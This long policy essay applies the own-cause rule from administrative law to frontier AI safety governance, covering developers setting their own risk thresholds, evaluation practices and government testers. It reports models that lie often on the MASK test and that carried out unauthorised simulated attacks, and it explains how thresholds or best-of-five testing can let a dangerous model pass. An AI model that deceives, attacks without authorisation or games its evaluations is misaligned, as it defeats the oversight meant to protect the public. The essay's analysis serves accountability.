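In May 1946 Lewis Silkin, the British minister for town planning, told a public meeting in Stevenage that the government was going to build a new town there. When the audience jeered, he said jeering was no use because it was going to be done. Parliament had not yet passed the Act that would allow it. Once it had, Silkin published a draft order, an inspector held an inquiry into the objections, and Silkin confirmed the order. Residents complained that he had made up his mind before he heard them. In *Franklin v Minister of Town and Country Planning* (1948), the House of Lords rejected the complaint. It held that Silkin had no judicial duty, so the law of judicial bias did not apply to him and he only had to give the objections genuine consideration.

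The House of Lords went further in *Alconbury* (2001). British ministers could take planning cases away from inspectors and decide them under policies they had written themselves. One case concerned a former airfield owned by the Ministry of Defence, so the government also had an interest as landowner. A lower court held that a minister could not be judge in his own cause where his own policy was at issue. The Law Lords unanimously reversed that ruling. Lord Hoffmann said the question was whether the minister was a judge at all. He thought that elected politicians should decide what the public interest requires, and that courts should make sure they act lawfully.

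American courts have had to set two standards for the same officials, because the Federal Trade Commission both makes rules about advertising and hears charges against individual companies. In the 1960s it charged Cinderella Career College and Finishing Schools with deceptive advertising. While the case was pending, the Commission's chairman gave a speech criticising newspapers that ran advertisements for "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". A federal appeals court sent the case back in 1970, holding that officials deciding a case must step aside if a disinterested observer might conclude that they had "in some measure" prejudged it.

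A later chairman, Michael Pertschuk, said publicly that advertisers exploited children's inexperience. In 1978 the Commission proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children, and the advertisers went to court to remove him from the proceeding. They won at first under the *Cinderella* standard, but the D.C. Circuit, which had set that standard, reversed the decision in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). It held that officials making a rule must step aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence that they have "an unalterably closed mind" on something critical to the outcome.

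The D.C. Circuit based this on a difference between two kinds of fact. To decide the *Cinderella* case, the Commission had to find out what one school had told its customers. To make a rule on children's advertising, it had to judge whether young children in general understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. Such judgments mix evidence with prediction and policy, and officials cannot make policy well without discussing it in public. Members of Congress, who also make policy, are not expected to keep an open mind before they vote.

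These decisions excuse officials for having strong opinions, which is different from having a stake in the outcome. Silkin and Pertschuk had firm views on public policy, but nobody suggested that they stood to profit. Only *Alconbury* involved money, which would have gone to the government rather than the minister. American ethics law is stricter about money. Federal officials generally may not work on a "particular matter" in which they have a financial interest, and under the government's ethics regulations that phrase covers some rules as well as individual cases. It covers safety standards for trucks, because they affect an identifiable group of companies, but not a change in how every taxpayer calculates depreciation. An official with a large shareholding in a trucking company therefore may not help to write the truck standards, though one who only has fixed opinions about trucks may.

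### Madison's objection

Courts give rule-makers more freedom partly because a general rule limits how much harm a bias can do. People who write a speed limit don't know which drivers will break it, and they have to obey it themselves. Locke wanted legislators to live under their own laws for much the same reason. A bad rule also affects many people, who can campaign against it and vote out its authors, while the victim of a biased verdict may be alone. But a rule's author may know exactly whom it will affect, may be exempt from it, and may not answer to any of the people who have to live with it.

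James Madison's *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution, applied the own-case rule to legislatures. Madison wrote that no man may judge his own cause, because his interest would bias his judgment, and that a group is even less fit to be both judge and party. He called many important laws "so many judicial determinations" about the rights of large groups, and said the legislators who make them belong to those groups. When a legislature passes a law on private debts, creditors and debtors both vote on their own case. Manufacturers and landowners do the same when it restricts imports. Madison thought taxes tempt legislators most, because every extra shilling the majority makes the minority pay is a shilling the majority saves.

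Madison accepted the reason for the own-case rule in legislation but not its usual remedy, recusal, because hardly anyone would be left to set taxes if interested legislators left the chamber. He hoped that a large country would contain too many groups for any one to win a majority, and in *Federalist 51* he relied on rival institutions to check each other. As Vermeule puts it, Madison's cure for a biased legislature was equally biased decisions by competing institutions. Vermeule doubts that this works, because officials may be more loyal to their party than to their institution.

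Vermeule argues that narrowing the rule to judges who are parties to a case or have money in it would exclude *Dr Bonham's Case*, the leading precedent in the common law. The conflict there arose because the college of physicians combined roles. Its share of the fines presumably went to its treasury and not to the officers who sat in judgment, and Coke objected at least as much to its power to imprison people, which earned it nothing. But a rule broad enough to cover the college also covers many modern agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, charged the Cinderella school and, after its own administrative law judge dismissed the charges, heard the appeal and found against the school. Even the supposed core of the rule has exceptions, because American federal judges decide lawsuits about federal judges' pay.

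Vermeule argues convincingly that a list of interests cannot settle where the rule stops. But he does not show that the difference between rules and verdicts is useless, since the college was sentencing one named man under an existing law. That difference also helps with certificates. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the Attorney General had certified that a federal employee was acting within the scope of his job when he caused an accident, which would have protected him from being sued. The Supreme Court invoked the own-case rule and held that courts could review the certificate. Vermeule considers this a strained use of the rule, because the Attorney General would at most have been favouring another federal employee. But she was at least applying a standard to a particular person, which is close to judging. A developer that certifies its own model is also applying a standard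 to a particular case, and has a much more direct interest in the result.

### When a rule resembles a verdict

Two U.S. Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver suggest a way to tell how closely a rule resembles a verdict. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to owners of nearby land. The Court held that the city could order the paving without hearing the owners, but had to hear them before it fixed what each would pay. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and the Court held that the owners had no right to a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that *Londoner* involved a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds". He wrote that when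 a rule affects a whole city, people are protected by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

Both cases are about the duty to hear people, but Holmes's reasoning also helps with the own-case rule. A rule-maker's stake can distort a rule only if the rule-maker has some idea how the rule will affect that stake. So the fewer people a rule binds, and the better the rule-maker knows how each of them will fare, the more the rule resembles a verdict. The table applies this test to several examples.

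| Rule | Whom it binds | What its author can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| A national speed limit | Every driver | Very little about any one driver |
| Denver's new valuation | Every property owner in the city | The same percentage increase for all |
| Limits on advertising to children | One industry | Which companies will lose most |
| Denver's paving charges | Owners near one street | What each owner will pay |
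| A law punishing a named person | One person | The whole outcome |

The United States Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws like the one in the last row. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down an Act that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees. The Court held that Congress had in effect tried and punished them.

Courts do not usually go this far. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), on which the D.C. Circuit relied in Pertschuk's case, the Supreme Court considered a government decision about what railways must pay to use each other's freight cars. The majority called it a rule because it applied to every railway. Two dissenting justices thought it was closer to a judgment, since it fixed what one railway owed another and could ruin particular lines. The majority's approach is easier to apply, because judges don't have to decide how few parties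 a rule can affect before it becomes a judgment, but the dissent's is a better guide to when a rule-writer's own stake should cause concern.

The test also suggests that a rule's author is less dangerous when the outcome is harder to predict. Members of Congress who vote on their own pay would otherwise know exactly who will benefit, but the Twenty-Seventh Amendment delays any change until after the next House election, when some of those who voted for it may have lost their seats.

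### Who knows where the line falls

Risk thresholds for frontier AI models resemble a verdict in two ways. They affect few companies, because few can afford to build such models, and each company knows far more than outsiders do about how its own models would fare. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 legislative proposal, would deliberately limit its rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. People in the industry could probably list most of the companies covered, even though the rules don't name them.

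Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a popular basis for thresholds because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, starts at 10²⁶. These round numbers look impartial, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had figures that the people making those estimates lacked.

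Even with this disclosure, outsiders can't tell how much computation Anthropic's largest models used. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that "most" could still be true if Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

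To see how someone could use such knowledge, suppose that developers A, B and C have equally capable models. A trains very efficiently and used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while B used 2 × 10²⁶ and C used 4 × 10²⁶. Outsiders estimate 5 × 10²⁶ for all three from the companies' hardware spending.

| Threshold | Models that outsiders expect it to cover | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | A, B and C | A, B and C |
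| 10²⁶ | A, B and C | B and C |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | A, B and C | C |

If A's staff write the rule, they can choose 10²⁶, point to California's law as a precedent, and exempt their own model while everyone else thinks the rule covers it. They need to know only their own figure. If B's staff write it, they can do the same with 3 × 10²⁶. Either company could also exempt its model from a lower threshold by not counting the later stages of training. Writing a rule that hurts a particular rival would take more information, because A would need to know B's or C's figures, which developers usually keep secret.

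Nothing suggests that Anthropic did any of this. California's legislators set the threshold in SB 53, and Anthropic called it "an acceptable starting point" while warning that it might miss some powerful models. The company has since asked for a threshold ten times lower, which a company seeking an exemption would be unlikely to do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it cannot see its competitors' figures. But when California chose 10²⁶, outsiders could not tell how many of the next year's Claude models would fall below it. They would have known no more if a developer had wanted that threshold for bad reasons.

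Someone who writes a rule can also gain an advantage by choosing what it measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss leaves out the effect of later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on pretraining, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. GPT-4.5 would therefore reach a limit on pretraining loss before o3, but would reach a limit on tested ability after it.

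Kaplan's objection seems right, because a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to put more effort into later training, which has its own risks. Anyone can assess that argument without trusting him, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company's preferred measure also happens to suit its next model. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic's alternative includes independent evaluators with access to developers' internal processes, who would be better placed to notice if it did.

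### Being consulted, voting and deciding alone

Even in court, the own-case rule does not shut interested people out altogether. The parties may argue for as long as the judge allows, but they may not sit on the bench. If a stake disqualified people from any part in making rules, taxpayers could not sit in a legislature that sets taxes, and the engineers who understand AI models best could not help to write thresholds for them. Jeutner made a similar objection to the Mosul opinion. This kind of objection works only against a rule that excludes interested people completely. For rule-making, it helps to distinguish between being consulted, having a vote and deciding alone.

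Having a stake is a good reason to be consulted. People who will have to follow a rule often know best what is wrong with it, and officials can disagree with them. The advertisers who failed to remove Pertschuk could still send the Commission their evidence and criticisms. Anthropic's request for a threshold of 10²⁵ was also only advice to legislators. Consultation becomes riskier when officials cannot check what they hear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. A legislator who has to rely on one developer's figures may in effect let that developer decide, even if only the legislator can vote.

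Voting gives an interested person more influence, but other votes can outweigh it. Legislatures generally accept this when a law affects their members in the same way as everyone else, and are stricter when a member has a private interest. In his 1801 manual of parliamentary practice, Thomas Jefferson used the own-case rule to explain why members should not vote on such questions. The Supreme Court quoted that passage in 2011, when it upheld a Nevada law under which a city councillor should not have voted on a casino project that employed his campaign manager as a consultant. Under the Mosul opinion, Britain and Turkey could likewise speak, but their votes did not count. On a committee writing AI thresholds, one developer's vote might do little harm. If developers held a majority and all wanted a lenient threshold, they would be like Madison's taxpayers who load the cost onto everyone else.

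A company that writes its own safety framework sets the thresholds alone, and they bind only that company. The people who write them know more than anyone else about how the company's models are likely to perform. If they change a threshold after seeing a model's test results, they come very close to judging that model.

A lenient threshold for biological weapons puts people outside the company at risk, so the company can't defend it as merely a promise about its own conduct, even if no law requires that promise. That defense would work if the consequences stayed inside the company, just as nobody would have minded if Littleton's lord had made rules for his own cattle on his own land. Holmes thought that people put at risk by a rule could rely on their power over whoever makes it. A company's customers have a little of that power, and voters in its home country have some through their government,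 but people in a country without a frontier developer have almost none.

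## What do frontier developers decide about their own models?

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, 16 companies promised governments that they would set their own risk thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

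The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would also develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none, so the only thresholds were those the companies had set themselves.

Signatories have done better at publishing frameworks than at keeping the promise to stop. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two of the original signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

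### Who decides under each instrument

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify, test and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The questionnaire sets no thresholds and the OECD does not grade the answers, so a company could answer truthfully and still have no limit on what it would release.

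The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and signing the code is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code, and about a thousand participants, including developers, could comment on the drafts. The developers were consulted but did not have a vote, and that distinction makes their role acceptable for a party with a stake.

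But the drafters gave most of the decisions back to the developers. Under the code's safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, defines its own tiers of risk and decides whether its model's risk is acceptable. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. The AI Office can ask questions, run its own tests on the model and seek a fine, but it does not approve models before release.

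The safety chapter also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer may skip them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It may also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

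In both cases the developer decides whether the exception applies, by comparing its new model with the older one or by judging which evaluators are qualified. The AI Office can dispute either decision afterwards, so these exceptions are closer to a security clause with a good-faith test than to a fully self-judging one. But the developer still decides whether anyone else should look at the model before its release.

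| Decision | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima reporting framework | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | Developer | Developer, if it has one | Developer, following the code's criteria |
| Choosing and running the test | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Interpreting the result | Developer | Developer | Developer |
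| Certifying the model | Developer | Developer | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| Hearing a challenge | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office, and then the EU's courts |

The usual argument for letting developers keep these decisions is that they understand their models best and that regulators cannot write rules as fast as the technology changes.

### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

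Companies could have scored much higher by copying one another's commitments, so the low marks do not only reflect a young industry's difficulty in meeting an older industry's standards. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, where the median was 20 per cent and the best commitments came to 75 per cent. Companies could therefore have promised much more about oversight without any new science.

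Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, in which staff check safety work they did not do themselves. Internal audit is about the weakest form of separation, because the auditor still works for the company. Several companies have since agreed, under the White House Accord of September 2026, to hire outside auditors. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and several measured the company's risk against what competitors were doing. If every company does this, a lapse by one loosens the limit for the others.

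SaferAI wants companies to adopt this kind of risk management, and one member of the team, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the proposal that the criteria come from. So SaferAI scored the companies against its own standard, much as the companies do when they assess themselves. The difference is that SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can check them. A more serious limit is that it scored only written promises. A company with a zero for internal audit may have auditors it never mentioned, and one with a good score may ignore what it wrote.

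The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators. It also sent each company a survey, and five returned it. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

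Some of the indicators reward agreement with the institute, such as whether a company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. Both count towards the grade for information sharing, so they do not affect the grades for safety frameworks. The individual experts' grades are confidential, which makes the index harder to check than SaferAI's scores. The index also provides little independent confirmation of those scores, because its four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four categories.

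The index is most useful on who holds power inside a company. Its reviewers wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure that connected crossing a threshold to the decision to deploy. So at OpenAI, at least, people who are also responsible for selling a model can make the final decision on its safety.

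### When a company's own rule gets in the way

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations. It favours binding standards that the companies do not write. Gallagher uses the group's record to argue for such standards in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The table lists three cases from that record with the companies' replies.

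| Model | The company's own rule | What the company did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A "High" rating for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment | Gave the model that rating, but admitted that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
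| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Evaluate again after "a material increase in performance" | Released an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, without publishing a new risk evaluation | The evaluation of the earlier model applied, and further tests had confirmed that the update was safe |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test | Released a model that scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply |

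None of the companies admitted breaking its rule. They argued about what the rule meant or which model it covered, which are the kinds of disputes that judges exist to settle. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on whether a model could work alone for long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and thought it was unambiguous, but nobody had the authority to rule on the question before the model shipped.

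The case against xAI is the clearest, because its rule set a numerical limit and the model far exceeded it. The case against Google depends partly on Gallagher's inference that the Deep Think update was probably running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later. The record covers only failures and does not count the times a company delayed a release or added a safeguard because its framework required it. It is good evidence that companies sometimes interpret their rules in their own favour, but it does not show how often.

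Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) went through four versions between February and May 2026. The February version dropped a commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but the pressure itself is what Hobbes called an unavoidable bribe.

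GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some of Anthropic's old commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will only "strive to advance". Other commitments, including security controls and filters on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, still bind Anthropic whatever its competitors do.

In the May version, Anthropic rewrote CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the old wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires that a model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, since replacing a specialist takes more than assisting a team. The change took effect on 26 May, two days before Anthropic released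 Claude Opus 4.8, so its staff almost certainly had most of that model's test results by then. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold, and the new one may well describe the danger better, but outsiders must rely on Anthropic's word for both. The August risk report also lists a revised threshold for the automation of AI research, which Anthropic disclosed in its list of changes.

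Laws that rely on these documents can make the problem worse. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing that. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which lists tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

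Anthropic has also reported its own mistakes. Its August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company downgraded its February verdict. It deserves credit for publishing this, but that verdict had stood for about six months, and the fault lay in systems that only Anthropic could see.

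### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's next model. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Much of the biological evidence that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card comes from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans, which graders then scored. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on one about rare earths.

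Some results suggest that the model has reached the threshold. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the slightly earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Other results suggest that it has not. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of bacteriophage experts, not from generalists whom the model had made into experts. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers only loosely relevant to the work, and it overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work.

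Mowshowitz accepted the finding but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The September card on Mythos 5.1 suggests that no single number would have. Anthropic had set "benchmarks of notable capability" in advance for its two automated tests of novel-weapons skills. On one test, predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, Mythos 5.1 beat the only benchmark. On the other, designing RNA sequences, it beat the lower of two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic treated both tests as early indicators and relied instead on experts' reports of the model's weak ideas and poor judgement.

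The human exercise in September was also ambiguous. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the contractor that ran the exercise agreed that generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario. But Anthropic decided that the remaining weaknesses were disqualifying, and it could cite its experts, none of whom had rated any model equal to a world-leading specialist.

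That is a defensible reading, since designing a new weapon requires judgement that a short test cannot measure. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agreed with the September finding but were more concerned about later models. They found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and warned that slow, subjective reviews by experts might not keep up. There is also some evidence against explaining Anthropic's decisions by self-interest alone. Anthropic ran many of its tests on a version without safeguards, to bring out the model's full ability. It also restricted Mythos 5.1's help with advanced biology even though it had ruled that the model fell short of CB-2, so the ruling mattered less than usual.

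Mowshowitz did reject another part of the November assessment, Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. One of the signs Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of the pace of research because of AI. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. With an estimate that close to 2 and that uncertain, the choice of how to measure the speedup may determine the result. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, though that conclusion could still be true.

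### How honest testers can pass the wrong model

Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives dangerous help in less than 10 per cent of trials. The model's true rate is 12 per cent, so it should fail. But nobody can observe the true rate. Testers have to choose the wording of the requests, the tools the model can use and the time it gets, and each combination gives a score somewhat too high or too low. Assume these errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

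With one setup, the model passes if the error is at least 2 points in its favour, which is one standard deviation. That happens about 16 per cent of the time.

If the testers try five setups and use the best score, the model fails only when it fails on all five. Each failure has a probability of 0.84, so the chance of five is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42. The model therefore passes about 58 per cent of the time.

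If the testers average the five scores instead, most of the errors cancel out. The standard deviation of the average is 2 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.9 points. The model passes only if the average is more than two of these standard deviations too low, which happens about 1 per cent of the time.

| How the testers decide | A model with a true rate of 12% passes | A model with a true rate of 8% passes |
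|---|---|---|
| One setup, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| The best of five | 58% | Over 99% |
| The average of five | 1% | 99% |

A team can end up in the middle row without lying. Suppose the first test comes back at 13 per cent. An engineer looks for a fault and finds a real one, because most tests have some, and the team fixes it and tries again. When a score comes in at 9 per cent, everyone is relieved and nobody looks for faults in that test. If the team is prepared to try five times, its chance of passing the model is the same 58 per cent, and it can give a good reason for every step. A team with no stake in the result might just as easily have looked for faults in the test that the model passed.

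A narrow pass is weak evidence unless outsiders know how many times the developer ran the test. After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on MASK, just under the limit of 50. On a test of a thousand questions, chance would typically move such a score by about 1.6 points. Nothing shows that xAI ran the test more than once, but outsiders could not tell from the published score if it had.

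The company could remove this particular bias if, before seeing any scores, it wrote down the setups, how it would combine the scores and what would justify throwing out a result. If it used the average of five scores, the dangerous model's chance of passing would drop from 58 per cent to 1 per cent, while a safe model would still pass 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic did something like this with the RNA test. It found and reported two measures that separated its recent models better, but kept the benchmarks on the original measures.

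A plan fixed in advance can still be lenient. If all five setups give the model too little time, they might all score it 2 points too low. The average would then centre on 10 per cent, the dangerous model would pass half the time, and adding more setups of the same kind would not help. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had this sort of error in mind when they asked whether a budget of one million tokens was enough. Averaging removes only the errors the setups do not share, and testers at the same company working to the same deadline are likely to make some of the same ones.

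The company also has to be unable to change the plan secretly. If only its own staff have seen the plan, they can revise it after a bad result, for reasons as sincere as the engineer's. To prevent this, the company would have to give someone it does not control a dated copy and a promise to report every test it runs.

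## Is a government an outside judge of its own country's AI models?

A government could hold that dated copy. Governments are separate from the developer, and some now employ people who can run the tests themselves. Britain and the United States both announced AI institutes in 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. But the own-case rule excludes anyone with a stake, not only the developer, and a government may have a large stake in its own country's AI companies.

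### What a government stands to gain

A government's most obvious stake is financial. The United States taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so when a release makes a developer more profitable, the Treasury gains about as much as an investor who owned a fifth of the company. The testers do not personally receive any of this money, but the physicians who fined Thomas Bonham probably did not personally keep his fine either.

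Governments also use the models. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) summarises reports that the National Security Agency and other American agencies kept using Mythos after the Pentagon had called it a supply chain risk. A government that is a customer wants a model to be safe, but it also wants the model soon. The Pentagon's warning suggests that a government's interests can also work against a developer, and a government in a dispute with a company is no better a judge of that company's models than a government that is its customer.

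Rivalry with other states can be part of a tester's job. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to evaluate American and foreign models for security risks and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. So a foreign government worried about an American model has to seek reassurance from a body whose duties include opposing that government's rules.

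Testers may also depend on the developer for access. After the UK's AI Security Institute published its first results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, it received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. The institute's findings depended on which version Anthropic supplied. A tester who wants access to future models has much the same interest as an arbitrator who hopes to be reappointed.

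Despite that interest, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This is good evidence that the institute is willing to embarrass a company it relies on, though outsiders cannot know what it has chosen not to publish.

The institute's independence is a separate problem, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Even if its researchers are impartial in a dispute about a model, they may work for ministers who have an interest in the outcome.

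### Whose complaint is it?

British judges routinely hear claims against British companies, and their shared nationality raises no concern. Sir Christopher Greenwood's nationality mattered much more when Mauritius took Britain to arbitration over the Chagos islands, because Britain was a party. Similarly, a government's AI testers may be outsiders when a complaint is against a domestic company but insiders when it is against their own government.

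Suppose an American thinks CAISI has been too lenient with an American model. The government shares many of this person's interests, since taxes pay for public services and a dangerous model would threaten Americans too. This person can also vote against the government. They may still have good reason to object, for example if officials are too close to the developer, but the government and the developer are at least different parties.

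A Kenyan with the same worry gets none of the tax revenue and can't vote in American elections. To them, the American government and the American developer are on the same side, so the government's certificate adds little to the developer's.

The UK institute could reassure the Kenyan more, because most of the models it tests are American. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) Britain collects much less tax from these developers than the United States does. But Britain is a close American ally that wants the developers' investment and needs them to keep sharing their models, which puts it in Vermeule's third ring, among judges with ties to someone who has a stake. China would have an obvious reason to reject it as a neutral judge of a dispute between American and Chinese developers.

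### What the institutes can do

| Body | Basis | Who grants access to a closed model | Who publishes | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, 2023 | The developer | The institute, sometimes on terms agreed with the developer | No |
| CAISI, United States | Part of a Commerce Department agency | The developer | CAISI | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of Chinese institutions, launched in 2025 | The developer | The network and its members | No |
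| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules on generative AI services, 2023 | The developer must submit to review | The regulator lists approved services | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public |

The UK institute and CAISI can tell ministers or the public that a model is dangerous, but neither can order the developer to withhold it. Bills in Congress would let the American government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026.

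The Chinese association is the nearest counterpart to the two institutes. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, build models, so it is even less separate from developers than the institutes are.

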